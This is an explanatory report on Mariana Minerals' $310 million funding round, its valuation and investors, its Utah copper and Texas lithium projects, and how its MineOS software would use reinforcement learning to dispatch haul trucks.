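# Mariana Minerals' $310 million funding round and its plan for AI-run mines

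## What is Mariana Minerals, and how are copper and lithium produced?

On 3 August 2026, Mariana Minerals, a San Francisco mining company, announced it had raised $310 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion from investors led by the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures. The company runs a copper mine and refinery in Utah and is building a lithium plant in Texas. It intends to operate both using its own AI software and very few people.

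Garfinkle (2026) reports in *To power AI, Khosla and a16z bet this startup can reinvent mining* that Turner Caldwell, the chief executive, founded Mariana in 2024 with Baker Tilney and Juan Lozano after nine years at the carmaker Tesla. Caldwell first worked there on manufacturing battery cells and cathode materials, and later led programmes in lithium, nickel and recycling, according to Fastmarkets' conference biography, *Turner Caldwell*. Price-Wright and McEntush (2025) write in *Investing in Mariana Minerals* that Lozano, the chief technology officer, had built machine-learning systems at the technology companies Affirm and Kite, and that Tilney, the finance chief, had founded an energy company that the commodity trader Vitol later bought. Both writers work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had already invested in Mariana.

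### A mining company that writes its own software

Mariana engineers, builds and operates mineral projects rather than selling software to miners, Caldwell said in a May 2026 episode of The a16z Show, *Energy, Minerals, and the Physical Stack Behind AI* (2026). He said software and machine-learning engineers, who make up about a quarter of the company, write tools for those projects. The tools form a platform called MarianaOS, which consists of MineOS for the mine, PlantOS for the refinery and CapitalProjectOS for construction.

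Mariana only works on deposits that someone else has already found and measured. TBPN Digest's *Mariana Minerals emerges from stealth with $65M Series A* (2025), a summary of an interview with Caldwell, describes three kinds of deal. Mariana can buy a deposit outright, take over an idle mine and refit it, or develop a deposit with its owner and split the cash once production starts. In each case, it designs the mine and refinery, raises the money, manages construction and runs the operation.

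Caldwell said on the podcast that Mariana owns mines because the people who run a site determine how fast it adopts technology, and most of them work with pen and paper and perhaps 150 scattered spreadsheets. An outside vendor cannot change that, but an owner can seat programmers beside operators and give both groups the same incentives. Owning mines is an expensive way to test software, though. A vendor whose product disappoints loses a customer, whereas Mariana has to pay for the mine, chemicals and wages however well the software works, and its income depends on the price of metal. In return, it keeps the whole gain if costs fall.

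Mariana chose small sites because of how large miners cut their costs. In InvestMETS's *Mariana wants to ‘go as fast as possible’, says CEO*, Caldwell argues that established companies have spent decades cutting costs through scale, with projects that can need $5 billion or $10 billion before they produce anything. They give little attention to deposits too small for that approach, even those that would need only a few hundred million dollars. Caldwell wants to "break that scale dependency with autonomy", since a mine that needs fewer people per tonne of metal might be profitable without being huge. He adds that experienced workers are leaving the industry faster than new ones arrive, so some mines could not find a full crew at any reasonable cost.

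This works only if the large miners passed over such deposits because of their size rather than their geology, and if labour makes up enough of the cost that removing it would make the deposits worth mining. The Utah mine is small. It produced about 2,500 tonnes of copper a year under its previous owner, according to Bloomberg Government's *Horowitz-Backed Firm to Revive Idled Utah Copper Mine* (2026). Mining there stopped in 2024, reportedly because of high costs and a shortage of workers, according to Roberts's *Mariana launches Copper One in Utah*. Automation directly addresses the shortage of workers, but it addresses the high costs only to the extent that they came from wages, delays and idle machines.

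### From deposit to metal

In the first stage, exploration, small companies called juniors survey the ground, drill out cylinders of rock and test them to estimate how much metal a deposit holds and at what concentration, or grade. *It's Time to Mine* (McEntush and Price-Wright, 2025) reports that most prospects never become mines, and that a good one may still need ten years or longer to become one. Increasingly detailed economic studies follow, and most juniors then sell to a company that can afford to build the mine.

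The new owner needs permits, which in the United States can involve federal, state and tribal authorities. The federal review of the Utah site ended in October 2025, six months after the project joined a federal program that publicly tracks permitting, according to the Permitting Council's *Lisbon Valley Copper Project Completes Federal Permitting* (2025). The Salt Lake Tribune's *Autonomous copper mine restarts in southern Utah as hiring expected to increase* (2026) reports that existing permits allowed Mariana to reopen the pit without waiting for new approvals. Miners use "brownfield" for sites like this one that already have a mine or plant, and often the permits for it, and "greenfield" for sites that have neither.

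Caldwell complains most about construction. On The a16z Show, he said that after permits are granted, a project can take up to five years to build and another three to five to reach its planned production rate. Mariana concentrates on this delay because he thinks faster permits and easier finance would not shorten it.

Work at an operating open-pit mine follows a repeating cycle. Drill rigs bore a pattern of holes, crews fill them with explosive and blast the rock, and shovels or loaders lift the broken rock into haul trucks. The trucks carry waste to a dump and ore to a crusher, which breaks boulders into pieces the size of golf balls, according to the University of Arizona Superfund Research Center's *Processing Copper Ores*.

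Much of the automation effort goes into trucks because producing copper means moving large quantities of ore. Copper commonly makes up less than 1% of the ore, according to the University of Arizona Superfund Research Center. If an ore contains 0.5% copper and the plant recovers four-fifths of it, each tonne of metal requires 250 tonnes of ore, not counting any waste rock that lay on top. *TENORM*, the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide to radioactivity in mining wastes, likewise gives several hundred tonnes of ore for each tonne of copper. These quantities are also why processing plants usually stand close to the mine.

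Processing separates the valuable part of the ore from the rest, and refining purifies it until it is pure enough for manufacturers to buy. Different companies often own the two steps. McEntush and Price-Wright consider this chemical work the most technically demanding part of the chain and its main bottleneck. China does most of it for lithium, nickel, cobalt, graphite and the rare earths.

### Two routes to copper

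Copper ores are broadly either sulphides, in which the metal is bound to sulphur, or oxides, in which it is bound to oxygen. Most sulphide ore goes to a smelter. Oxide ore usually goes through a wet process at ordinary temperatures, which consists of heap leaching followed by solvent extraction and electrowinning (SX-EW). Both routes produce copper cathode, a sheet of refined metal about 99.99% pure. The plant counts in the last row come from *Copper*, the US Geological Survey's annual summary (Flanagan, 2026).

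| | Smelting route | Leaching route |
|---|---|---|
| Usual ore | Sulphides | Oxides, and some sulphides |
| Getting the copper out of the rock | Mills grind the ore to powder, and air bubbles float the sulphide grains out of a slurry as a concentrate | Acid trickles through a heap of crushed ore and dissolves the copper |
| Removing most impurities | A furnace melts the concentrate, and the smelter casts the copper into slabs called anodes | An organic liquid picks the copper out of the acid and releases it into a cleaner, stronger solution |
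| Final purification | A current dissolves the anodes and plates the copper onto a sheet (electrorefining) | A current plates the dissolved copper onto a sheet (electrowinning) |
| US plants in 2025 | 2 primary smelters, 2 primary electrolytic refineries | 14 electrowinning refineries |

The Utah site uses leaching. Caldwell's *Copper One* lists an open pit, a heap bioleaching operation and an SX-EW refinery. In bioleaching, bacteria help break down sulphide minerals that acid alone attacks slowly, so the type of ore does not by itself determine whether a mine uses leaching or smelting. Leaching is commercially useful because the site can turn its own rock into finished metal. A mine that relies on smelting has to send its concentrate to a smelter, often abroad, because the country has only two primary smelters.

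Caldwell also writes in the same essay that refiners have to fit the process to the minerals in the ore, so what works on one site's rock does not work at another. He blames this for much of the difficulty of adding copper capacity anywhere. Yet Mariana plans to build ten projects in ten years, using data from each one to improve the software for the next, and Caldwell told Garfinkle that the company is designing that software to be as general as possible across metals. It is unclear how much data from a copper heap in Utah can improve the software for a lithium plant in Texas. Purchasing, scheduling and maintenance probably carry over better than chemistry does.

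### Where lithium comes from

Commercial lithium comes from hard rock and from brine, which is very salty water. The usual hard-rock mineral is spodumene. Miners dig and crush it much like copper ore. A plant then roasts and leaches it, purifies the solution and crystallises a lithium compound that battery makers can use.

The traditional treatment for brine is slower and needs less machinery. Operators pump the water into large shallow ponds and let the sun concentrate it, which McEntush and Price-Wright say often takes 12 to 18 months. Direct lithium extraction, or DLE, replaces the ponds with a plant where a sorbent (a solid that captures lithium), a solvent or a membrane removes the lithium and leaves most of the other salts behind. DLE can in principle also use brines that nobody would evaporate.

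*Lithium* (Jaskula, 2026), another Geological Survey summary, lists 26 hard-rock and 12 brine operations that together accounted for most of the world's output in 2025. The only commercial-scale production in the United States came from a brine operation in Nevada. Newer American projects tend to use DLE, according to IDTechEx's *How Will Uncertainty in Greenland Shape American Lithium Production?* (2026). Mariana's Texas plant is one of these projects. Its brine is produced water, the salty water that comes up with oil and gas and that drillers must otherwise treat, reuse or dispose of. The project therefore needs no pit, trucks or explosives.

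### Remote control, self-driving machines and orchestration

People in mining use "autonomous" for several different things. One is remote control, where a person drives the machine from a control room, away from dust and blasting. This is safer for the operator, but the mine needs about as many operators as before unless each can handle more than one machine.

A self-driving machine works without anybody at the controls. The best-known case is autonomous haulage, in which trucks drive themselves between loading and dumping points. It was in use well before Mariana existed. Roberts points to autonomous mines in Australia, China and Chile, and to the Bagdad copper mine in Arizona. At the Utah mine, Mariana buys this technology from Pronto, whose truck system steers by cameras and satellite positioning, and from the Swedish manufacturer Sandvik, which provides the drills.

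People apply the labels loosely to the drills. When Mariana Minerals announced the April 2026 restart, it described autonomous drilling in which operators monitor several machines at once from a control centre. The Salt Lake Tribune called the same equipment remotely operated, and Roberts called it semi-automated. Mariana Minerals (2026) gave a more useful description when it announced the partnership with Sandvik: the drill moves itself between holes, positions itself, drills and handles its own pipes, so it is a self-driving machine that a person monitors.

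Remote-controlled and self-driving machines still need instructions about what to do next. Caldwell told CNBC, in remarks that InvestMETS quotes, that a driverless truck can find its way from A to B, but a human still tells it where A and B are. Orchestration means choosing A and B for every truck, drill and loader throughout the shift. If a loader breaks down, somebody has to decide which trucks to divert, whether the other loaders can take them without a queue, and whether the crusher will run short of ore in the meantime. Mariana wants MineOS to make these decisions. The company is building this part of the system itself, and it would be the main difference between its mine and others with driverless trucks.

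Mariana has chosen reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error. The software takes an action, receives a numerical score called a reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn the highest total over time. In a mine, the action might be a truck's next destination and the reward the ore delivered by the end of the shift. The total matters because sending every truck to the nearest loader looks best for a minute or two but then produces a queue. Developers usually run the training in a simulation, where a bad decision has no real consequences, and the result depends heavily on how closely the simulated mine resembles the real one.

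PlantOS applies the same method to other choices, such as temperatures, flow rates and chemical doses. Caldwell said on the podcast that he aims to take people out of those decisions altogether. The mine had not reached that point at the time of the funding round. He described it to CNBC as "hybrid autonomy", with drivers still in a handful of vehicles.

### Mariana's sites as of August 2026

- **Copper One, San Juan County, Utah:** copper mine and refinery; Mariana bought it in late 2025 and resumed mining in April 2026.
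- **Lithium One, East Texas:** plant to extract lithium from produced water; construction began in late 2025, and Mariana Minerals (2026) plans commercial production for the first half of 2027.
- **Unnamed nickel site, United States:** under development in July 2025, according to Price-Wright and McEntush.

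## Who invested the $310 million, and what does the $1.5 billion valuation mean?

Khosla Ventures led the $310 million round, which was Mariana's Series B (start-ups usually label their funding rounds by letter). A lead investor normally negotiates the share price and puts in one of the largest sums. Andreessen Horowitz and Breakthrough Energy Ventures, a climate-technology fund that Bill Gates founded, invested again. Mariana named eleven new investors in its announcement. Most are investment firms, such as Greenoaks, StepStone Group and Greycroft, but they also include BHP Ventures, the Japanese trading company Mitsubishi Corporation, and In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies. Mariana did not disclose how much each of them invested.

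Khosla Ventures had already invested in Mariana before this round. Its founder, Vinod Khosla, said in the announcement that the firm had backed the company "from day one", and Jacob Lorinc's *Horowitz-backed firm to revive idled Utah copper mine* (2026), on the news site MINING.COM, lists the firm among the Series A investors. A firm that already owns shares gains on paper when the next round values them more highly, so a price that an existing investor negotiates is weaker evidence of the company's value than one a newcomer sets. But eleven new investors accepted the terms.

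Mariana says it will use the money to continue building its Utah and Texas sites, add projects towards its goal of ten, and extend MarianaOS. It gave no breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how much will go to equipment and construction and how much to software engineers.

### What the strategic investors might want

The Next Web's *The AI boom runs on metal* treats the list of backers as a sign that venture capital, industry and national security are all betting on the same idea. That may be too strong, because a large company can buy a small stake just to watch a technology develop. None of the investors discussed below has published detailed reasons for investing, so their motives can only be inferred.

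BHP is one of the world's largest miners, and Garfinkle lists it among Mariana's future competitors. It probably wants an early look at software it could use itself. Lorinc reported in March 2026 that BHP was exploring a related project, a deal with Faraday Copper to restart a historic copper mine in Arizona. BHP also seems to be making several such investments. In June 2026, Terra AI (2026), which builds software for modelling what lies underground, announced that it had raised $20 million from investors including Khosla Ventures and BHP Ventures.

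Mitsubishi trades metals, so it might want the right to buy Mariana's copper or lithium, or a chance to invest directly in later mines. Mariana has not announced a sales contract with Mitsubishi.

The Next Web calls In-Q-Tel the CIA's venture arm. It could be interested in the metal, since defence equipment needs copper and batteries, or in software that coordinates machines from several manufacturers at a remote site. Mariana has also been seeking federal help. Raineri's *Lobbying Report* (2026), filed in April, lists the subjects he raised for the company with Congress and the White House, including "funding, risk mitigation" and making Mariana the "primary industry partner for the domestic mineral supply chain policy". An investor with intelligence connections might make federal help easier to get, although it does not entitle Mariana to any public money.

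### How a planned $50–100 million became $310 million

Mariana closed its Series A in June 2025 and announced it in July. TBPN Digest puts that round at $65 million. In the same week, Mining Magazine's *Silicon Valley considers other critical minerals* reported that the company had raised $85 million. The extra $20 million could be earlier seed money or money for a particular project.

In March 2026, Axios reported, citing two people familiar with the plans, that Mariana was preparing to raise $50 million to $100 million that summer at a valuation of $700 million before the new money. Mariana began selling securities before the summer. Innolope's *Mariana Minerals Co*, a tracker's summary of a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, records that the company had raised $73.5 million of a planned $76.0 million by 7 April. Companies must submit this filing within 15 days of the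 first sale, so sales probably started no earlier than 23 March.

The $73.5 million falls within the range Axios reported. It may equally have been a first instalment of the Series B or a separate sale, since Innolope does not link the filing to any round.

Neither Mariana nor its investors have publicly explained why the final round was three to six times the size of the planned one. Several developments in the meantime could have increased demand for the shares. Mining restarted in Utah in April, which gave investors a working site to inspect, and by August copper was selling for more than $14,000 a tonne, according to InvestMETS. Investors were also putting large sums into industrial automation. Mariana may also have decided that $100 million would not be enough for a business that has to build refineries.

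### The arithmetic of the valuation

A pre-money valuation is the value that a company and its investors agree on, excluding the new cash. Adding the cash gives the post-money valuation, and dividing the cash by the post-money valuation gives the new investors' stake. The stake that $310 million bought in Mariana therefore depends on whether the $1.5 billion is a pre-money or post-money valuation. The table assumes that all $310 million bought newly issued shares in the parent company at one price.

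| | $1.5 billion includes the new money (post-money) | $1.5 billion excludes the new money (pre-money) |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the round | $1.19 billion | $1.50 billion |
| New money | $0.31 billion | $0.31 billion |
| Value after the round | $1.50 billion | $1.81 billion |
| Share bought in the round | about 21% | about 17% |
| Rise over the $700 million in the Axios report | 70% | 114% |

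The $1.5 billion figure comes from Garfinkle, who does not specify which kind of valuation it is. Mariana's announcement gave no valuation. Cooley, its law firm, gave none in *Mariana Minerals Raises $310 Million Series B* (2026), and neither did Reuters in *Mariana Minerals raises $310m to expand US critical minerals projects* (2026). The Next Web repeats the figure but credits Fortune, the magazine Garfinkle writes for, so it is not a second source.

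The $1.5 billion valuation is more likely post-money than pre-money. Garfinkle writes that Mariana "has now raised $400 million total and is valued at $1.5 billion", which most naturally describes the company including the new cash. Headline valuations of start-ups are also usually post-money. That makes 21% the better estimate, but no source confirms it.

The estimate would change if Mariana sold the shares in stages. Suppose the $73.5 million in the April filing was part of the Series B, and those investors paid the $700 million pre-money price Axios reported. They would have bought 9.5% of the company. If others then invested the remaining $236.5 million at a post-money valuation of $1.5 billion, they would have bought 15.8% and diluted the April investors to 8.0%. Together, the two groups would hold about 24% from the round. This is only an illustration, since Mariana has not published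 the price of any instalment.

The $1.5 billion valuation is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares, which doesn't mean that a buyer would pay that much for the company. The newest shares usually carry extra rights, often including a liquidation preference, which lets investors take their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If Mariana were sold for only $500 million, a plain stake of about 21% would bring the Series B investors about $103 million, while a standard preference would let them take $310 million. Investors with this right can therefore agree to a high valuation with less risk than it implies. Mariana has not said whether its investors have it.

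Current sales can account for very little of the $1.5 billion valuation. At August's prices, the Utah mine's previous output of about 2,500 tonnes of copper a year would bring in roughly $35 million before costs. Investors are mostly paying for mines that Mariana has yet to expand, build or buy.

TBPN Digest reports that Caldwell thinks Mariana can buy neglected deposits for little or nothing relative to their net asset value, which is roughly the cash a mine should generate over its life, discounted to today's money, minus its debts. Better software would then make the deposits profitable, provided they were cheap because of their size and not their ore.

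### Why the fundraising totals do not match

Mariana and the press have given several figures for the total raised.

| Date | Total raised | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $85 million | Mining Magazine |
| April 2026 | about $85 million of venture finance | Roberts |
| 21 April 2026 | $100 million | Mariana Minerals, announcing its use of inspection robots |
| 27 April 2026 | $120 million | Mariana Minerals, announcing the mine's restart |
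| 3 August 2026 | about $400 million | Mariana Minerals, announcing the Series B |

Subtracting $310 million from $400 million leaves about $90 million, which is close to the $85 million figure but well short of the $120 million that Mariana gave in April. The $120 million figure would have brought the total to $430 million. The April filing makes the numbers harder to match, because if the $73.5 million came on top of the original $85 million, Mariana had already raised $158.5 million before it announced either of its April totals.

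One possible explanation is that some of the Series B money arrived in spring, so it appears in both the $120 million and the $310 million. Another is that Mariana counted different things in April, when it referred to "total capital", and in August, when it referred to "total parent and project capital".

Project capital is money for one mine or plant. An investor might buy part of the subsidiary that owns the site, or lend to that subsidiary with the site as security. Either way, the investor has a claim on that site's cash but owns none of the parent company. Orion, an investment firm that specialises in metals, agreed to provide both project and parent capital in a deal with the miner Capstone Copper. According to Sidley (2025), the law firm that represented Orion, the firm agreed to take a 25% stake in a $2.3 billion joint venture with Capstone, which will develop two Chilean projects,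 and to put $10 million into Capstone itself. Adding the two investments would give a total for "parent and project capital" but would not show how much of Capstone Orion owned.

Mariana's $400 million has the same limitation. Garfinkle writes that it "includes capital that goes to the mines", which could mean outside investment in the subsidiaries, loans, or parent money that Mariana spent at the sites. The answer also affects how much of the parent the new investors own. If $50 million of the Series B had gone into a subsidiary, the other $260 million would have bought about 17% of a parent worth $1.5 billion, instead of 21%. Calling the whole $310 million a Series B suggests that it bought parent shares, but Mariana has not published a breakdown to confirm this.

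### An investor with stakes in both customer and supplier

Andreessen Horowitz also has money in Pronto, which supplies Mariana's self-driving truck system. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick was about to buy Pronto through his robotics company, Atoms. Atoms has since built its mining division around Pronto, according to The Next Web's *Travis Kalanick raised $1.7B for his robotics comeback, and Uber chipped in*.

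Atoms announced in July that it had raised $1.7 billion, less than two weeks before Mariana announced its own round. SiliconANGLE's *Travis Kalanick’s industrial automation startup Atoms raises $1.7B in funding* (2026) reports that Andreessen Horowitz led the investment. Ben Horowitz, the firm's co-founder, is joining the Atoms board, according to PYMNTS's *Uber Co-Founder Kalanick’s Atoms Secures $1.7 Billion to Build Physical AI*. Innolope's record of the April filing lists Erin Price-Wright, who helped write the firm's explanation of why it invested in Mariana, as a Mariana director. Andreessen Horowitz will therefore have people on the boards of both companies, one of which buys from the other.

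Such links are common in venture capital, and they can help if the two companies share data and fix faults faster. They could also make Mariana slower to replace Pronto with a better or cheaper rival. Nothing suggests that the July investment influenced the original choice, because Mariana had already named Pronto as a supplier in April.

Garfinkle quotes Kalanick on the importance of American mines: "You cannot lead in the AI century without a domestic supply chain." She identifies him as the head of Atoms but does not mention that Atoms owns one of Mariana's suppliers. He may well be right, but his company stands to sell more equipment if investors agree with him.

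### Comparison with KoBold Metals

KoBold Metals, a Californian company founded in 2018, has raised more than Mariana to apply AI to an earlier stage of mining, the search for deposits. Pringle (2025), in *AI-powered mining firm backed by Bill Gates and Jeff Bezos*, describes two KoBold programs. TerraShed turns more than a century of public and private geological data into visualisations, and Machine Prospector uses them to suggest where undiscovered ore may lie. KoBold's best-known success is a large copper deposit in Zambia.

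KoBold raised $537 million in January 2025 at a valuation of $2.96 billion, but its current valuation is less certain. In November 2025, Axios reported that KoBold was seeking another $200 million and had secured $163.43 million. Premier Alts, which tracks private companies, records $280 million for that fundraising in *KoBold Metals*. It still valued KoBold at about $3.0 billion in October 2026 because it had found no newer price. Clay's *How Much Did KoBold Metals Raise?* (2026) gives a valuation of $4.17 billion and attributes it to secondary market data, meaning sales of existing shares between investors, but Premier Alts found no such sales. The January 2025 valuation is old but safer to use.

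On that basis, Mariana reached about half of KoBold's valuation in two years. The two valuations were fairly similar relative to the money each company had raised. KoBold had raised $1 billion by January 2025, according to African Mining Market's *KoBold Metals raises US$537 million in Series C funding*, so investors valued it at about $3 for each dollar raised. Mariana's figure is about $3.75, although the total it raised includes an unknown amount of project capital.

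The two companies would have to justify those valuations in different ways. One exceptional discovery can be worth billions of dollars and pay for many failed searches, which suits venture investors. Mariana avoids the risk of finding nothing, but a single small site is unlikely to justify $1.5 billion, so it has to repeat its cost savings at many sites.

Many of the same investors have backed both Mariana and KoBold. Andreessen Horowitz, Breakthrough Energy Ventures, BHP Ventures, Mitsubishi and Earthshot Ventures all took part in KoBold's 2023 round, according to its legal adviser, Latham & Watkins (2023), and StepStone joined in 2025. They may see the companies as complementary, since KoBold finds deposits and Mariana develops them. Because the companies share investors, their valuations are not wholly independent judgements about what AI is worth to mining.

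### How companies usually pay for mines

A mine needs most of its money before it sells anything. The trade publication Skillings lists the traditional sources as equity, bank debt, streaming or royalty agreements, equipment finance and strategic partners. Equity usually comes first, because a company with an undeveloped deposit has no income to repay a loan. Once engineers have produced a detailed design and cost estimate, lenders may pay for part of the construction, generally taking the mine as security.

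Developers can also raise cash by selling metal in advance. In an offtake agreement, a customer commits to buying future output. The customer may pay part of the price early, or its commitment may give a bank enough confidence to lend. A streaming company pays a lump sum for the right to buy part of the output later at a low fixed price. A royalty holder pays for a percentage of the mine's revenue. With these deals, the owner avoids issuing shares but gives up some of the gain if metal prices rise.

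Recent American projects show how much construction costs and how developers combine these sources. Mesabi Metallics is completing a $2.5 billion iron ore mine and pellet plant in Minnesota. Its owner, Essar Group, put in more than $2 billion of equity, and a specialist mining credit fund is lending another $520 million, according to AAP. In Arizona, Ivanhoe Electric is seeking up to $1.1 billion from the Export-Import Bank of the United States for its Santa Cruz copper project, Shine reports. The company had already taken a two-year, $200 million loan while it looked for longer-term money. The Metalnomist's *Ivanhoe $200mn Santa Cruz copper project loan targets first cathodes by 2028* (2026) describes the loan's interest rate as high and calls it the price of speed.

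The closest parallel to Mariana's Utah purchase is Pumpkin Hollow, a copper mine in Nevada whose owner raised $80 million of equity to restart it. The site already had more than $800 million of infrastructure, according to Engineering News' *$80m equity financing paves way for Pumpkin Hollow restart*, and the owner was discussing advance sales with customers. Venture investors can sometimes afford to restart an existing mine because someone else has paid for most of the equipment. Expanding one is harder to finance. Caldwell wants to spend $1 billion or more in Utah over a decade, according to Roberts, which is over three times the Series B.

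Venture funds seldom pay for that sort of construction alone. They expect many investments to fail, so they need the successes to return many times their cost, usually within about ten years. A mine can take most of that time to reach full production, and the size of its deposit limits what it can earn. Selling shares would also reduce the existing owners' stake in Mariana. If the company raised $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of $1.5 billion, the new investors would own 40% of it. A loan would leave ownership unchanged, but repayments would be due even if the new equipment started late.

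Venture money suits the riskier early work of finding out whether the software lowers costs. If it lowers them in Utah, Mariana could show lenders that record and borrow for later sites. Roberts reports that, with copper prices high, the company also hopes to fund growth with cash from the Utah mine. If copper prices fell, the mine would bring in less cash, and lenders would be most reluctant to replace it then.

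## How would the software direct the trucks and drills?

Other companies sell Mariana the systems that run its trucks and drills. Mariana wants its own program, MineOS, to decide what each machine does next.

### The trucks and drills that Mariana buys

Pronto's system comes as a kit that makes an ordinary haul truck driverless. It fits trucks from different manufacturers, so a mine can convert the ones it already owns.

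Pronto says Caterpillar and Komatsu trucks using the camera kit hauled more than 1.8 million tonnes in under eight months at a limestone quarry in Lake Bridgeport, Texas. It says the trucks adapt to new loading and dumping points without help from an engineer. Transponders help them avoid vehicles with human drivers.

Fog, dust and snow can frequently stop trucks that rely on optical sensors alone, according to Pronto. In February 2026, it introduced two versions of its system that add radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Pronto designed these for deep hard-rock mines and still recommends the camera version, its cheapest, for quarries. Mariana has not said which version it bought, but it mentions only cameras and satellite positioning, which matches the camera version. That version may be good enough for a small pit with quarry-sized trucks.

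Sandvik's AutoMine system does the equivalent job for drills. Global Mining Review's *Sandvik supplies autonomous drill rig head to Mariana Minerals’ Copper One mine* reports that Mariana ordered one DR410i rig, which drills blast holes 152 to 251 mm wide, in early 2026. Sandvik had delivered the rig by late April but was still commissioning AutoMine on it. One person can watch several rigs from a control room, but this saves little labour at a mine with only one rig.

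Mariana also bought Deswik, Sandvik's mine-planning software. Engineers use such software to decide which blocks of rock to mine over the coming weeks or years. MineOS will therefore probably work within a plan that people draw up in Deswik, at least at first.

### What MineOS adds

To take over from human dispatchers, MineOS has to receive the position and condition of every machine and send back commands that the machines accept.

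Suppliers often build their systems to work separately, so connecting them takes some effort. Mines also tend to own equipment from several manufacturers. North American Mining's *State of the (autonomous) haul* (2024) describes a draft international standard, ISO 23725, for linking driverless haulage systems to fleet management software. According to International Finance, Caldwell told TechCrunch that Mariana would integrate Pronto's system directly into MineOS. Mariana has not said whether it uses the draft standard or a private connection. The choice would affect how easily it could change suppliers.

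Mariana Minerals has mostly described how the drill would send data to the software, rather than how the software would direct the drill. A drill bores more slowly through hard rock, so its speed helps engineers judge how much explosive each hole needs. Mariana says MarianaOS will use these readings to improve blast design, route material, schedule maintenance and plan production. Better blasting would also let loaders fill the trucks faster, because the rock would break into smaller, more even pieces.

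Computers already assign trucks at some mines, so Caldwell's remark that humans still tell driverless trucks where to go is a little too broad. *Challenges of Applying Deep Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Dispatching* (2020) describes two approaches in the industry. Under fixed allocation, a truck serves the same shovel for a whole shift, which needs no live data. Under dynamic allocation, software or a dispatcher chooses a new destination after each load, based on current conditions. MineOS would make that choice in a new way, possibly without a person correcting it.

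### A worked example of the dispatch problem

*Digging for Decision Trees* (2024), a case study in learning dispatch strategies, defines the truck dispatching problem as assigning trucks to shovels and dumping places during production. A truck needs a new assignment each time it finishes loading or dumping. Trucks may have to queue to load or dump, and the dispatcher tries to keep the waiting time low.

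Mining engineers use a ratio called the match factor to check whether a fleet suits its shovels:

match factor = (number of trucks × loading time) ÷ (number of shovels × truck cycle time)

The cycle time is how long a truck takes to load, drive, dump and return without queuing. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from Mariana. They assume one shovel, a 4-minute loading time and a 28-minute cycle.

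| Trucks | Match factor | Loads per hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.86 | 12.9 | The shovel stands idle 14% of the time |
| 7 | 1.00 | 15 | The shovel is always busy and no truck waits |
| 8 | 1.14 | 15 | Each truck waits 4 minutes per trip |

The eighth truck adds fuel use and wear but no output, because the shovel cannot load more than 15 trucks an hour. Suppose the mine opens a second shovel, B, slightly farther from the crusher than the first, A. A round trip to B takes 30 minutes, which is longer than a trip to A, but moving the eighth truck to B adds two loads an hour.

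If the software sends each truck to the nearest free shovel, that shovel may be busy by the time the truck arrives. Suppose shovels A and B are both idle, A is 10 minutes from the crusher and B is 11, and three trucks leave the crusher a minute apart. All three would go to A, because it is still free when the second and third trucks leave. The table compares this with sending the second truck to B, assuming the crusher can take two trucks at once.

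| Truck | Leaves at | Nearest free shovel | Better assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | minute 0 | A, delivers at minute 28 | A, delivers at minute 28 |
| Second | minute 1 | A, waits 3 minutes, delivers at minute 32 | B, no wait, delivers at minute 31 |
| Third | minute 2 | A, waits 6 minutes, delivers at minute 36 | A, waits 2 minutes, delivers at minute 32 |

By minute 32, the trucks have delivered three loads under the better assignment but only two under the simple rule, which has left shovel B idle while trucks queued at A.

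Counting the trucks already on the road would fix this mistake. *OpenMines* (2024), which presents a mine simulator, includes a rule that does this, called shortest processing time first. The rule adds up the expected wait and loading time at each site and picks the site with the lowest total. *Challenges of Applying Deep Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Dispatching* criticises such rules for using only local, short-term measures such as waiting time. The best choice for one truck can leave the next four with only poor options.

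No dispatch method can eliminate all waiting. Firouz Khodayari, a mining engineer manager at Mariana, told The Salt Lake Tribune that with automation "you don't have congestion, you don't have queue times". But loading and driving times vary, so even in a perfectly matched fleet, trucks will sometimes wait for a shovel or a shovel for trucks. A mine can nearly eliminate queues by running fewer trucks, but then its shovels stand idle more often. Good dispatching reduces the combined loss from waiting trucks and idle shovels.

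### Training software to dispatch trucks

Reinforcement learning replaces the hand-written rule with a policy, a function that takes a description of the mine and returns a truck's next destination. Mariana has not published its design, but *Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum-inspired Adaptive Direct Policy Guidance for Truck Dispatching* (Meng, Tian and Zhang, 2025) describes such a policy in detail.

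- **State:** what the policy knows when it decides. This includes the truck's location and load, travel times, traffic on each road, queues, equipment under maintenance, tonnes produced so far and time left in the shift.
- **Actions:** the destinations open to the truck. After dumping, it can go only to a loading site, and after loading, only to a dumping site.
- **Reward:** the researchers tested one version that counts only the tonnes produced by the end, and another that also rewards progress along the way and subtracts points for waiting, traffic jams and long drives.

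Counting only the final tonnage measures success more directly, but it makes learning slow because a shift contains hundreds of decisions, and one total at the end gives little information about which of them helped. The more frequent scores solve this but can distort the policy's behaviour. For instance, if the penalty for waiting is too large, the policy may avoid a busy shovel even when it is the best choice.

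A copper mine would also need a more careful reward than total tonnes moved. Waste is often a shorter drive away than ore, so a policy rewarded equally for both could move plenty of rock while the crusher ran short of ore. It could also neglect waste that crews must clear to reach next month's ore. Mariana would have to include the mine plan in the reward or restrict the policy to choices that fit the plan.

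Timing causes another difficulty. Reinforcement learning usually gives less weight to rewards that arrive later, and standard methods apply this discount once per decision. In a mine, two decisions may be seconds or several minutes apart, so a busy period would shrink future rewards more than a quiet one of the same length. Meng and colleagues apply the discount to elapsed time instead:

V(now) = r + γ^Δt × V(next)

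Here V is the total expected reward from a given state onwards, r is the immediate reward, and Δt is the time until the next decision. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With a γ of 0.99 per minute, a reward ten minutes away counts for about 90% of its value, regardless of how many other trucks need orders in between.

The policy starts untrained, so it can spend much of its early training on poor choices. Meng and colleagues therefore used the shortest-processing-time rule as a teacher. At first, training pushes the policy towards the rule's choices. The push weakens as the policy's choices come to match the rule's, and stops once the policy produces more than a set tonnage. After that, the policy can depart from the rule wherever doing so gives better results.

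The simulator used for this training must model loading times, road speeds and breakdowns realistically, so Mariana has a practical reason to collect data from every machine. No mining took place at Copper One for more than a year before April 2026, so Mariana initially had little recent data from its own trucks to build the simulator.

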